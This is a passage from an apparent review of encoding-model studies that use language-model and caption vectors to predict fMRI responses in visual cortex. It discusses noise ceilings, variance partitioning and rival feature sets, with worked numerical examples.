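A numerical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 30% of the variance in each person's responses at some location is common to everyone, 20% is stable but peculiar to that person, and 50% is noise. A perfect model fitted to one person could explain the first two parts, so its correlation could reach √0.5, or 0.71. The average of seven other people contains only the common part, plus a seventh of the variance from individual peculiarities and noise. Its correlation with the person's responses would be

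$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1 \times (0.3 + 0.7/7)}} \approx 0.47$$

A model with a score of 0.47 would match the other seven people but still be well below the highest possible score. Even with an unlimited number of other people, the agreement would rise only to 0.55. Maier and colleagues prove that whenever people's weights differ, the correlation between one person and the average of the others stays below the true ceiling, however many people take part.

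Some researchers include the person's own data in the average to get an upper bound. In the example, the correlation with the average of all eight people would be 0.62, which is also below 0.71. Maier and colleagues therefore advise against this method when the repeats come from different people.

The problem is smaller for RSA. Doerig and colleagues divided their RSA scores by the correlation between one person's dissimilarities and the average of the other seven people's. Basic RSA fits no weights, so the language vectors give the same dissimilarities for everyone. But the average of seven people still contains noise, which makes the ceiling too low. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* corrects for this by squaring the correlation between the person and the average of the others, then dividing by the reliability of that average. With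 the numbers above, that reliability is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and 0.47² / 0.75 is 0.30. The square root, 0.55, is the highest correlation possible for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

A low ceiling may also have contributed to the 2021 claim by Schrimpf and colleagues that GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one fMRI dataset. To estimate the ceiling, they fitted a linear model to predict one person's responses from other people's, repeated this with increasingly large groups, and extended the resulting curve to an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, now conclude that this procedure underestimates the ceiling. It relies on the assumption that adding people soon stops improving the predictions, and it doesn't account for linear models with more predictors generalising less well from the same amount of data. They suggest this may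 explain why language models often score above the ceiling in later studies that use the procedure.

### Fitting the model on one person and testing it on another

When researchers fit a model separately for each person, it can predict activity well in all of them with different weights. A location might respond differently to animals and tools in one brain, and to indoor and outdoor objects in another. The same vectors could predict both responses equally well, so the two locations would look alike on a map of prediction scores.

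To check for this, Doerig and colleagues fitted the caption model on one participant and tested it on the others. They fitted weights for each location in the first person's brain, found the matching location in another person's brain, and correlated the model's predictions with the responses there. They report that the model generalised across participants. The relation between a caption's content and the brain location that responds to it is therefore at least partly the same in different people.

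A score from this test depends on both how similar the brains are and how well the researcher has aligned them. If two people's face areas lie a centimetre apart and the alignment does not correct for it, predictions from one person will fail in the other, even if both areas respond identically. A successful prediction is therefore more informative than a failed one, and scores will usually be lower than those from a model fitted and tested on the same person.

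Researchers could run the same test on the three people in THINGS-fMRI. All three saw the same photographs, so they would have to hold out concepts as well as a person. For example, they could fit the weights on one person's responses to 684 concepts and test them on another person's responses to the remaining 36.

### What three people can establish

If vectors from text predict a voxel's responses to hundreds of held-out concepts far better than chance in one person, that is enough to show that such vectors can partly predict how a human visual cortex responds to objects. Finding the same result in two more people makes a fluke unlikely. If each test had a 1% chance of a false positive at a given location and the errors were independent, all three tests would give false positives there only once in a million times.

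Errors that come from the pictures, however, are shared across participants. If sofas evoke a response in PPA because the photographs show living rooms, they will do so in all three participants, and would in a hundred. Adding participants who see the same photographs therefore makes the result more certain but does not help identify its cause.

We also can't learn much from three people about how common an effect is. If one person in five lacked it, all three participants would still show it 51% of the time, and all eight in a sample of eight would show it 17% of the time. If all three show the effect, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of the population has it. For eight out of eight, the figure is 69%. These calculations assume random sampling and a test with no errors. They probably understate how common an effect is when it depends on basic features of the visual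 system. Decades of earlier research have found areas such as FFA and PPA in most people, so it would be surprising if vectors that separate faces from places worked in only a third of brains.

The strength of an effect is harder to generalise to other people than its existence. If true scores are normally distributed across people, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it with three participants, and from about two thirds to twice the measured value with eight. If three participants' models reached 20%, 25% and 30% of the ceiling, a fourth participant's model could plausibly reach 10% or 40%.

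Differences in data quality also make it harder to compare participants. Hebart and colleagues found that the noise ceilings were particularly high in the first two participants, although the pattern was similar in all three. If the model explains less raw variance in the third person, the reason may be noisier measurements rather than a difference in that person's concepts. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this on average, but the third person's ceilings are also less certain, and more of that person's voxels are likely to fall below the 5% cut-off. A claim that the vectors fit one participant better than another would need to hold among voxels with similar ceilings.

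## Which visual regions are predicted, and why early visual cortex is among them

Researchers plot each voxel's prediction score on a map of the cortex and compare the map with the areas they marked in separate scans. Vectors from text predict activity best in the later visual areas, as expected. They also predict some activity in early visual cortex, which is harder to explain.

### Results by region

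Xu and colleagues found that the LLaMA3-70B vectors predicted responses across much of the visual cortex and in some regions outside it. The predictions were strongest in LOC and in the category-selective areas for faces (OFA and FFA), bodies (EBA) and scenes (PPA and MPA). Predictions in V1 also passed the significance test. The researchers published these results as colour maps, which look similar for all three participants. They didn't give a score for each region, so readers can't tell how much better the category-selective areas did than V1.

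In the one participant whose recordings Güçlü and van Gerven reused, the share of voxels that word2vec significantly predicted rose from 3.4% in V3 to 19.1% in LO, the part of the object-selective cortex on the side of the brain. Among the significant voxels, the average correlation ranged from 0.168 in V2 to 0.267 in LO, which corresponds to about 3% and 7% of the variance. Of all the significant voxels, 54.9% lay further forward than LO, and their average correlation was 0.266.

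Noisy recordings could produce a similar pattern, because fewer voxels pass the test where the signal is poor. But in the same participant, the wavelet model did better than word2vec from V1 to V4 and worse in LO and areas further forward. The recordings from the early areas were therefore good enough for a suitable model to predict their activity.

Bonner and Epstein compared word2vec with object2vec, a model they built by applying word2vec's method to lists of the objects in 22,210 labelled scene images instead of to sentences. In object2vec, a stove and a kettle get similar vectors if they appear in similar scenes. Word2vec did best in LO and the posterior fusiform region (pFs), which together make up LOC. Object2vec did best in PPA, especially towards the front. A third model used people's ratings of how large each object is and how firmly it stays in one place. The table gives each model's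 p-value in each region.

| Region | word2vec | object2vec | Size and stability ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 0.0024 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LO | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| pFs | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| OPA | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| PPA | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Retrosplenial complex (MPA) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

These p-values do not rank the regions by accuracy. For example, word2vec has the same p-value in LO and OPA, but its predictions were more accurate in LO. The result for the ratings in early visual cortex is unclear because the paper reports it as significant in the text but gives a p-value of 0.14 in the figure.

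Captions of whole scenes predict activity in a similar set of regions. Doerig and colleagues found significant predictions across the higher visual areas on the underside and side of the brain and in the parietal lobe.

### Predicting selectivity from new sentences

A fitted encoding model can also predict the response to a sentence that describes none of the photographs in the experiment. Doerig and colleagues used this to check whether their caption model reproduced the known preferences of each brain area. They wrote five sentences about people, such as "Her face was beautiful", and five about places, such as "Houses along a street". They turned each sentence into a vector, predicted the response at every location in the brain, and subtracted the average prediction for places from the average prediction for people.

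The sentences about people gave higher predictions in FFA, OFA and EBA, and the sentences about places gave higher predictions in PPA and OPA. Five sentences about food, such as "A bowl of soup", gave higher predictions than the people sentences in regions that an earlier study had found to respond preferentially to food.

The researchers chose the sentences informally. They also did not correct these maps for the number of locations tested, so about 5% of the locations with no real difference would still appear on them. But chance would not explain why the coloured patches fall inside the areas marked in separate localiser scans.

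A bigger limitation is that the preferences come from the brain recordings used to fit the model, which included responses to thousands of pictures of people and places. The language vectors only had to place "Her face was beautiful" closer to captions about people than to captions about streets. A model that encoded only whether a scene contains people would produce much the same map.

*Probing the content of semantic representations in body-selective regions* (Yashiro, Sawayama and colleagues, 2026) used a caption model to look for finer preferences in EBA. Across the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the model's predictions correlated with EBA's average response at 0.44 to 0.72. The researchers then predicted EBA's response to all 73,000 scenes from their captions, sorted the captions by predicted response, and counted which kinds of object appeared together. Predicted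 responses were highest for people with sports equipment, somewhat lower for people with vehicles or with accessories such as umbrellas, and lowest for scenes without people.

The same analysis of the measured responses to 1,000 shared scenes did not even separate scenes with people from scenes without them. The ranking of sports, vehicles and accessories therefore depends on how accurate the model's predictions are for the much larger set.

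### What a coloured patch means

A correlation of about 0.11 can pass the significance test, so a large patch of colour may consist mostly of weak predictions.

The threshold can also make the vectors seem to fit one region much better than another when the regions differ only in noise. Suppose the vectors capture 10% of the explainable variance in every voxel of two regions, and the noise ceiling in R² is 0.5 in the first region and 0.1 in the second. The expected correlations are then 0.22 and 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.11, nearly every voxel in the first region would appear on the map, but only about 40% of those in the second.

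Even a strong prediction may depend on just one or a few broad distinctions, such as that between living and non-living things. Watson and Andrews combined the 66 odd-one-out dimensions into five components, chosen to predict brain responses as well as possible. With these five numbers per concept, their model explained up to about 48% of the variance in the group-average responses to 240 held-out concepts.

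One of the components contrasts large artificial objects with animals, food and body parts, and the place areas responded more strongly to the large artificial objects. LLaMA3-70B's vectors also separate natural and living things from artificial ones. They could therefore predict activity in the parahippocampal place area (PPA) well without capturing how its responses to a sofa and a kitchen chair differ.

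Two areas can also have similar scores for different reasons. Contier and colleagues found that the face areas and EBA had very similar weights on most of the 66 dimensions and differed mainly on the one labelled "head-related". A map of scores does not show such differences, so researchers also have to examine the weights.

### Predicting within a category

Researchers can test whether a score depends on a broad distinction by calculating the correlation within one category, such as animals. A model that contained only the distinction between living and non-living things would then score zero.

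A good model will also score lower within a category. The invented voxel's concept averages have a signal variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.2. If half of the signal variance comes from the difference between living and non-living things, the ceiling among animals is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 0.33, instead of 0.50. Chance correlations are also larger with 100 animals than with 720 concepts, typically about 0.10 instead of 0.04. A weak result may therefore only reflect too little data.

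Yashiro and colleagues examined differences within a category, but used features of the pictures instead of language vectors. They selected 100 photographs of people and had five raters judge how fast the people seemed to be moving. They also measured the number of people, the area that bodies and faces covered, the distance of the largest body from the centre, and the contrast.

Apparent speed, the number of people and body size correlated with responses in many parts of EBA, while the other features explained little. When the researchers separated the features' overlapping contributions, apparent speed best explained responses in the largest share of EBA in seven of the eight participants. They excluded neighbouring areas that respond to real motion, so those areas do not account for the result. Apparent speed mattered much less in photographs of animals and vehicles.

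EBA thus responds differently to different pictures of people, and a caption about someone hitting a tennis ball could convey part of that difference. But the correlations of 0.44 to 0.72 come from scenes both with and without people, so they could depend mainly on whether people were present. Suppose half the scenes contained people, and the average response to them was higher by 1.5 times the standard deviation within each half. Predicting the response only from whether a scene contained people would then give a correlation of 0.6.

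### Four explanations for early visual cortex

The simplest explanation for prediction in early visual cortex is that photographs of related concepts share image features. Broccoli and lettuce tend to fill a photograph with fine green texture, while aeroplanes and helicopters often appear against a smooth sky. A V1 voxel's response, averaged over 12 photographs, might therefore be strong for lettuce and weak for helicopters. A linear model fitted on those two concepts could then predict the responses to broccoli and aeroplanes. The vectors would only have to place broccoli near lettuce and aeroplanes near helicopters, without containing any information about texture or sky.

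The vectors may also contain visual facts learned from text, for example that lemons are yellow. Xu and colleagues interpret their V1 result this way, suggesting that a model trained only on language can infer information that low-level visual areas process. If so, the vectors could predict the effect of an object's colour or texture on visual cortex activity even when other objects of the same kind look different.

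Feedback is another possibility. Higher visual areas send signals back to V1, so once a person has recognised a hammer, V1 activity could change depending on what the object is. The memory task in the Natural Scenes Dataset might add to this effect because participants may have silently captioned the scenes, as Doerig and colleagues acknowledge.

Finally, people may attend to some objects more than others or move their eyes towards them. Attention to a face can raise activity in the part of V1 that represents the face's location, and a glance at the face shifts the whole image across V1. If animals attract more attention than tools, any vector that separates animals from tools could predict the resulting difference in V1 activity.

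| Explanation | With image features added to the model | With pictures that break the link between kind and appearance | When the prediction begins to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared image features | Language vectors add nothing | Prediction fails | With the first response in V1 |
| Visual facts learned from text | Language vectors add nothing | Prediction fails | With the first response in V1 |
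| Feedback from higher areas | Language vectors still help | Prediction still works | Later |
| Attention and eye movements | Language vectors still help | Prediction still works | Later |

### Testing image features as a rival

Two analyses of the THINGS recordings support the role of shared image features. Contier and colleagues searched 26,107 pictures for those that best matched each region's weights on the 66 dimensions. The best matches for V1 to V3 contained fine, colourful, repeating patterns, which were finer for V1 and V2 than for V4. The dimensions labelled "grid/grating-related" and "repetitive/spiky" were associated mainly with early visual cortex.

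The most predictive of Watson and Andrews's five components contrasts food and plants with people and artificial objects. Food and plants were associated with stronger responses in early visual areas, probably because pictures of them are highly textured, as the researchers suggest. The researchers' model gives every photograph of a concept the same scores, as a language vector does, and still predicted early visual responses to held-out concepts. A language vector that separates food and plants from everything else could predict these responses in the same way.

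Doerig and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with this. Vectors of full captions matched brain activity significantly better than vectors of the captions' nouns alone in the higher areas, but not in early visual cortex. The things in a scene are a good guide to its textures, and knowing what they are doing may add little. However, a non-significant difference is only weak evidence for this.

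A direct test would compute image features from the photographs, average them over each concept, and check whether adding the language vectors to these features improves predictions for V1. Xu and colleagues compared their vectors with word vectors and human similarity judgements, but not with features computed from the photographs. Their V1 result therefore does not separate meaning from appearance, and shared image features are enough to explain it. Güçlü and van Gerven did test wavelets, but in a separate model, so they showed that wavelets predict V1 better than word2vec does, but not whether adding word2vec to wavelets improves the predictions.

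Wavelets alone may also be too weak a comparison model. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes an encoding model built from interpretable image features. Local wavelet energy contributes only about 10% in V1 to V3, and under 3% in FFA and PPA. The V1 model relies more on features that describe surface geometry. If a comparison model omits such features, their contribution may be wrongly attributed to the language vectors, because the features correlate with the kind of object.

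The same problem arises when researchers ask what images add to text. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) uses two participants from the Natural Scenes Dataset and changes only how the text vectors are made, keeping the pictures, brain responses and visual features fixed. It warns that the extra variance credited to one set of features also depends on how well the other set explains the same responses. Researchers should therefore try several strong image models before concluding that language vectors add something in V1.

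### Pictures with matched backgrounds

Bonner and Epstein's images of isolated objects come closer to separating kind from appearance. The researchers chose backgrounds that made AlexNet's similarities unlike those of the word vectors, and word2vec still predicted responses in early visual cortex (p = 0.0024). They did not correct this value for testing two models in six regions, but multiplying it by 12 gives 0.03, still below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Natural backgrounds therefore cannot be the only reason word vectors predict early visual activity.

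Shape could still be one reason word vectors predict early visual cortex. The researchers scaled each object to fit a square frame without changing its proportions, so long, thin objects covered a narrow strip of the visual field. They also compared the word vectors with AlexNet using RSA, which does not reweight the features. Regression can pick out a few directions in the word vectors that vary with elongation or roundness, even when the word-vector and AlexNet similarities barely correlate overall.

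The location of the signal is also slightly uncertain. Bonner and Epstein blurred the brain images, so some activity from neighbouring areas may have spread into the voxels they counted as early visual cortex. They chose voxels that responded more to scrambled objects than to scenes, and did not trace the borders of V1 to V3.

Object2vec did not predict activity in early visual cortex, which suggests that an object's usual surroundings have little effect there when the picture does not show them. This would be evidence against one kind of feedback, in which seeing a stove brings a kitchen to mind and changes early visual activity. It would not rule out feedback about the object itself. A stricter experiment would match the shapes as well as the backgrounds, and check the match with a regression from word vectors to image features at each position in the visual field.

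### Separating visual facts from kinds of object

Concept vectors could predict how an object looks because they encode visual facts or because they encode similarity of kind. Adding image features to the model cannot distinguish these explanations, but predicting V1 responses within a category could help. Among fruits, for example, a vector would need some information about colour, shape or texture to predict that lemons and strawberries produce different responses. That information might still be indirect, since berries resemble one another in both kind and appearance, so the best test cases are objects that look different from the objects most similar to them in kind.

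Visual facts probably explain only part of the V1 result. The LLaMA3-70B vectors capture colour, texture and shape poorly. Xu and colleagues also removed from the 66-dimensional description everything the language vectors could predict. The remainder still predicted activity in low-level visual areas, so the vectors lack some visual information relevant to those areas.

### Timing, feedback and attention

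The slow fMRI response combines the first signals from the eyes with any later feedback. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, can track changes within milliseconds. The first signals reach V1 within about a tenth of a second, and feedback about an object's identity must arrive later. If language vectors predicted V1 activity from the first response, feedback could not explain it.

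*The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) predicts EEG recordings at each moment from a vision network, from a language model and from both together. Subtracting the variance explained by the language model alone from the variance explained by the combined model gives the vision network's unique contribution. Subtracting the vision network's variance instead gives the language model's. But scalp electrodes pick up activity from many areas at once, so a late contribution from the language model could reflect activity in FFA rather than feedback to V1. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to combine the EEG timing with fMRI's information about location.

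Covering part of every photograph would test for feedback using only fMRI. If a grey patch always hides the lower right quarter, the V1 voxels for the middle of that quarter receive the same input for every object. A successful prediction there could come from feedback but not from shared image features. Participants would have to keep their eyes still, because a glance to the left or upwards could move those voxels' receptive fields onto the visible part of the picture.

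Participants' eyes can stray even when they are told to look at a central point. People typically need about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, so there is time for one during the photographs in THINGS-fMRI, which are shown for half a second, and for several during the scenes in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which are shown for three seconds. Researchers could use an eye tracker to add gaze position to the model, then check whether the language vectors still improve its predictions for V1.

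To test whether the predictions depend on attention to the objects, researchers could give participants a demanding task at the central point, such as detecting small changes in its colour, while the photographs appear around it. The predictions should become much less accurate if they depend on attention, but should stay nearly as accurate if they depend on image features, because the same textures and edges still reach V1.

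## Comparing language vectors with rival sets of features

To interpret the language vectors' score, researchers have to compare it with the scores of other descriptions of the same objects, using the same brain data and held-out concepts. Suppose the LLaMA3-70B vectors explain 10% of the variance in a voxel's averaged responses. If a list that records only whether each object is an animal, a food, a vehicle or something else explains 9%, most of what the language model learned from text adds little to the prediction. If the list explains only 1%, the vectors contain information beyond these categories that helps predict the voxel's responses.

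### Choosing the rivals

Each kind of rival represents a simpler explanation of why language vectors predict brain activity.

| Rival features | What they contain | What it suggests if language vectors add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | A 1 for each category the object belongs to and a 0 for the others | The prediction depends only on broad categories |
| Static word vectors | Information about which words occur near the object's name | A large model and a definition are unnecessary |
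| Human similarity judgements | The properties people use when they compare objects | The vectors predict nothing beyond what those properties predict |
| Image features | Colours, textures and shapes computed from the photographs | The prediction could come entirely from how the objects look |
| Vectors from an untrained language model | Traces of the words in the definition, mixed by random weights | The model's training makes no difference |

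An untrained model with the same structure as LLaMA3-70B but random weights is a serious rival, even though it contains no knowledge about objects such as hammers. It still receives each object's definition, and if two definitions share a word such as "tool" or "mammal", even random weights can turn them into somewhat similar vectors. The untrained model could therefore predict some brain activity because the people who wrote the definitions described similar objects in similar words.

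Xu and colleagues compared their vectors with static word vectors and human similarity judgements. They did not test category labels, image features or an untrained model on the brain data, so their results do not rule out three of the simpler explanations in the table.

### Dividing up the explained variance

Two sets of features can have similar scores because they predict the same part of a voxel's response or because they predict different parts. Variance partitioning distinguishes these cases. The researcher fits one model with the language vectors, one with the rival features, and one with both sets side by side. Suppose the language vectors explain 0.10 of the variance in the responses to held-out concepts, the rival explains 0.12, and both together explain 0.14. Then

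$$\text{unique to language} = 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.02$$

$$\text{unique to the rival} = 0.14 - 0.10 = 0.04$$

$$\text{shared} = 0.10 + 0.12 - 0.14 = 0.08$$

Four fifths of what the language vectors explain is therefore variance that the rival could explain as well.

In general, the unique variance of a set of features *A* is the joint score minus the score of the other set, *B*:

$$R^2_{A,\text{unique}} = R^2_{A\&B} - R^2_B$$

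The accepted manuscript of Xu and colleagues' paper subtracts the score of *A* instead, which gives the unique variance of *B*. This must be a mistake, because with the numbers above, the unique and shared parts of the language score have to add up to 0.10, but the printed formula would give 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which is the rival's score. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. If the researchers had used that formula to calculate the main results, the maps of the two unique parts would have been swapped. But they also estimated the unique parts with a method that does not use this subtraction, and the resulting maps looked similar.

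Even if two sets of features explain much of the same variance, they may not contain the same information, and the brain region may not represent the information they share. Suppose a voxel responds to fur. Two sets of features that both separate animals from other objects would explain mostly the same variance in this voxel, even if neither contained any information about fur.

The parts can also be negative. If the joint model scored only 0.115, the unique part for language would be −0.005. This can happen because the joint model has more weights to estimate, and errors in those weights can lower its score more than the extra features raise it. The shared part is negative when the joint score is higher than the sum of the two separate scores. For example, if each set of features scored 0.05 alone and the joint model scored 0.14, the shared part would be −0.04.

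### Why small unique shares are unreliable

The variance that only the language vectors explain is often small, so even modest distortions matter. The penalty in ridge regression introduces one when the two sets of features differ in scale. If the rival features vary ten times as widely as the language vectors, they can have the same effect on the predictions with weights a tenth as large. Because the penalty depends on squared weights, it is a hundred times smaller for the rival features, so the joint model will shrink the contribution of the language vectors much more.

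Researchers can reduce this problem by putting both sets on the same scale or giving each its own penalty. The EEG study described in the previous section did something equivalent by multiplying the vision network's features by 1 − *α* and the language model's by *α*, then using cross-validation to choose the *α* that gave the best predictions.

Noise in the brain data also makes the unique share uncertain. With 720 concepts, a unique share of 0.02 has a standard error of roughly 0.01, even if the fitted weights are perfect. Dividing by a noise ceiling of 0.25 scales both numbers up, giving 8% of the explainable variance with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Averaging over many voxels reduces the error less than averaging independent measurements would, because all the voxels responded to the same 720 concepts and neighbouring voxels share much of their noise.

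Errors in the features are harder to notice. Suppose a voxel's noise-free response depends only on how animal-like an object is, and two sets of features both measure this property, each with an independent error whose variance is a quarter of the property's. Either set alone would explain 80% of the variance in the noise-free response. The two together would explain 89%, because averaging the two measurements reduces the error. So each set would have a unique share of 9 percentage points, even though both measure the same property. A small unique share for language therefore does not show that the vectors contain a kind of information the rival lacks.

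### Matching lengths and removing overlap

Xu and colleagues used SVD to shorten the language vectors from 8,192 numbers to 66 or 300, depending on the rival's length. They call their estimate of the language vectors' unique variance conservative because shortening the vectors removes information. But shortening can also inflate the estimate of the rival's unique variance, because SVD keeps the directions in which the language vectors differ most, which may not be the ones most relevant to the brain. If SVD discards information about colour that the rival also contains, the regression will attribute the variance explained by that information to the rival alone.

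Their second method, orthogonalisation, avoids this problem by using the full vectors. It can test what the language vectors add to a rival set of features.

1. Predict each number in the language vectors from the rival features, and keep only the errors.
2. Predict each voxel's responses from the rival features, and again keep only the errors.
3. Use what remains of the language vectors to predict what remains of the responses, testing on held-out concepts.

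The R² from the last step is a share of the variance that the rival features leave unexplained, not the total variance. If the rival features explain half the variance in a voxel, a unique contribution of 0.02 of the total variance becomes an R² of 0.04.

Orthogonalisation also depends on the regression penalty. To find out what the rival features add, researchers have to remove the part of them that the language vectors can predict. Because each language vector has 8,192 numbers and THINGS has only 1,854 concepts, a regression without a penalty could reproduce the rival features exactly and leave nothing to test. Xu and colleagues used ridge regression, which includes a penalty, for this step. But if the penalty is too strong, some information that the language vectors contain will stay in the remainder and be wrongly counted as unique to the rival.

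The two methods therefore have different weaknesses. Both gave similar maps in all three participants, so the main pattern is probably not due to shortening the vectors or to the exact way the overlap was removed.

### Human similarity judgements

The 66-dimensional description of the THINGS objects is the most informative rival that Xu and colleagues tested. Contier and colleagues explain that it is based on odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made in an online experiment. A computer model learned 66 scores for each object that predict these choices. No score is negative, and most are close to zero.

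In this kind of model, the similarity between objects *i* and *j* is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{66} x_{ik}\, x_{jk}$$

where *x* is an object's score on dimension *k*. Suppose a lemon scores 2 on "food-related" and 1 on "yellow", a strawberry scores 2 and 0, and a yellow raincoat scores 0 and 2. The similarity is 4 for lemon and strawberry, 2 for lemon and raincoat, and 0 for strawberry and raincoat. The model therefore predicts that most people will choose the raincoat as the odd one out.

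Contier and colleagues used this description to test whether categories are enough to explain responses in visual cortex. They assigned the objects to 50 categories, such as animal, clothing and vehicle, and added labels for photographs that showed faces or body parts. For each category, they found the dimension that best identified it. Some dimensions best matched several categories, so 30 dimensions were left to compare with the 52 labels.

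In higher visual areas, the dimensions and labels shared a median of 19% of the explainable variance. The dimensions alone explained a further 10%, and the labels alone 2%. In early visual areas, the shared part was 4% and the dimensions alone explained 8%. Graded scores on the dimensions thus predicted brain activity better than the labels did. Part of their advantage may come from visual detail, because the researchers used CLIP to estimate separate scores for each photograph.

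The LLaMA3-70B vectors also contain graded information and can partly predict all 66 scores. They would probably outperform category labels too, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

Xu and colleagues compared the language vectors with the original 66 human scores per object. Both sets of features explained much of the same variance, especially in higher visual areas. The language vectors also explained a modest amount of variance that the human scores did not, mainly in the same areas. The human scores explained a larger amount that the language vectors did not in early visual areas, including V1 and V2. The researchers published these results as maps rather than as numbers for each region.

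The large shared part supports the claim that the vectors are partly human-like, because much of the brain activity they predict can also be predicted from the properties people use to compare objects. But broad categories could produce much of this overlap, since both sets of features separate animals, food and vehicles. The part predicted only by the language vectors is weaker evidence. The 66 scores are imperfect estimates from a limited number of choices, so the language vectors could add a little by measuring some of the same properties with different errors.

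The human scores' advantage in V1 and V2 is easier to explain, because people made their choices while looking at photographs, so the yellow of a particular lemon could directly affect its scores. The language vectors lack much of this information about colour, texture and shape. They failed more often on odd-one-out choices that depended on dimensions they captured less fully, with a correlation of −0.822 across dimensions.

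### Static word vectors

The comparison with FastText was more one-sided. Xu and colleagues found that the language vectors explained considerably more variance than FastText did throughout visual cortex, and that adding FastText to them explained very little more. DeConf, which has a separate vector for each meaning of a word, did better than FastText, but the overall pattern was the same.

The researchers conclude that the brain's encoding of concepts goes beyond word forms. Part of the language model's advantage over FastText may come from the definitions, which remove the ambiguity of words such as "bat". DeConf also avoids this ambiguity but still explained less, so ambiguity probably doesn't account for the whole advantage. However, DeConf builds on word2vec, a much simpler model trained on far less text. The comparison therefore does not show whether LLaMA3-70B did better because of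 its training data, its many layers or the definitions used as input.

A comparison within LLaMA3-70B is easier to interpret because only the prompt changes. In the same brain regions, vectors from prompts with 24 examples explained slightly more unique variance than vectors from prompts with one example. So the extra examples seem to improve the predictions of brain activity a little, as well as the model's answers.

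### Which words in a caption matter

Researchers can remove words from captions and measure how much the match with the brain weakens. Doerig and colleagues did this using RSA in early visual cortex and in three groups of higher areas, which lie on the underside of the brain, on its side and in the parietal lobe.

Their simplest description recorded which of COCO's 80 object categories were in the picture. They then tried averaging the FastText or GloVe vectors of the category names, and using an MPNet vector for the whole list of names. The MPNet vectors usually matched brain activity better than the simpler descriptions of the same categories. Full captions did much better than all of these in every region. This is unsurprising because a caption can also mention places, actions and objects outside the 80 categories.

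The researchers then gave MPNet only the nouns or only the verbs from the captions. Full captions matched brain activity significantly better in every region, except that nouns did about as well in early visual cortex. Adjectives, adverbs and prepositions on their own matched very poorly. The researchers also gave MPNet every word of the caption one at a time and averaged the resulting vectors, but this did worse than the full caption in every region.

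Doerig and colleagues conclude that relations among the words are important. These relations can't depend much on word order, because scrambled captions, whose MPNet vectors are nearly the same as those of the originals, matched the brain about as well. The researchers suggest that MPNet may be able to recover the meaning of a simple caption from its words. For example, if the words are "road", "dirt", "car" and "driving", the car is almost certainly driving on the dirt road.

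The averaged words may also have done worse because a simple average gives "a" and "on" as much weight as "dog", whereas a sentence model can give more weight to informative words. An average weighted in the same way would be a fairer comparison. If it matched brain activity as well as the full captions did, the captions' advantage would come from emphasizing informative words rather than from relating words to one another.

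In *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes*, McMahon, Conwell and colleagues (2024) used three-second video clips of people's actions, each described in a sentence. In higher visual areas on the underside of the brain, nouns alone predicted responses well and verbs alone did not, as in earlier work with photographs. On the side of the brain, nouns and verbs did about equally well, but removing the verbs from the sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the nouns.

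These results are compatible with those of Doerig and colleagues, because nouns can account for most of the match in an area while the rest of the caption still adds a reliable amount. That amount depends on the area and the pictures. Verbs matter more for a clip of two people dancing than for a photograph of a hammer, so tests of concept vectors that use photographs of objects lose less by leaving actions out.

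### Machine-written captions

Bavaresco and colleagues varied both the captions and the language models that turned them into vectors. They used the 906 pictures that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen at least once. Five models that take images as input each wrote a caption of at most two sentences for every picture. For comparison, the researchers used one of each picture's five human COCO captions, chosen at random.

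The table gives averages for each type of caption. The noun and adjective counts are estimates based on average caption length and the average share of each kind of word. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Source of the caption | Words | Nouns | Adjectives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11 | 4 | 1 | 134 |
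| Phi-4 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| LLaVA | 13 | 4 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Pixtral | 31 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Molmo | 37 | 11 | 6 | 13 |

The researchers turned every caption into vectors with five text-only models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding. They then fitted encoding models for the face-, body- and place-selective areas, using five-fold cross-validation. In every condition, the predictions were significant in at least 90% of the voxels.

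With Qwen3 Embedding, the estimated correlation rose from 0.34 for COCO captions to 0.37 for the best machine-written captions in body areas (Qwen2.5-VL), from 0.29 to 0.31 in face areas (Pixtral), and from 0.32 to 0.36 in place areas (Molmo). The gains are consistent but small, and averaging the five COCO captions removes them.

The long captions are more fluent, contain more adjectives and name more than twice as many things, so the study cannot show which of these differences matters most. Doerig and colleagues' results suggest that the nouns do. Adjectives alone did very poorly in their study, though they could still help by describing the nouns in a longer caption.

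RSA gave a different ranking in place areas. With Qwen3 Embedding, the machine-written captions again did better than the COCO captions in face and body areas, but four of the five machine-written types did significantly worse in place areas. The match with face and body areas peaked at layer 24 of Qwen3 Embedding, while the match with place areas peaked at layer 31. A conclusion about the best caption or layer may therefore hold for only one region or method.

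Bavaresco and colleagues also used similarity judgements from the same eight people, who had arranged 100 of the pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Some caption vectors matched these arrangements better than any vision model the researchers tested. Caption vectors thus have a greater advantage over vision models in predicting similarity judgements than in predicting activity in visual cortex.

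In all three studies, the things named in a caption matter a great deal, and a fuller description usually predicts more than a bare list of objects. The studies differ on how much the rest of the caption adds. Doerig and colleagues found that full captions clearly beat nouns in all the higher areas, while McMahon and colleagues found a strong dependence on nouns on the underside of the brain. Bavaresco and colleagues did not remove any words, so their results can't settle the question.

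### Language models against vision models

Vision models have only a small advantage over language vectors in the higher areas of visual cortex. This is surprising because a vision model computes its features from the photograph, so it can use details that a caption omits.

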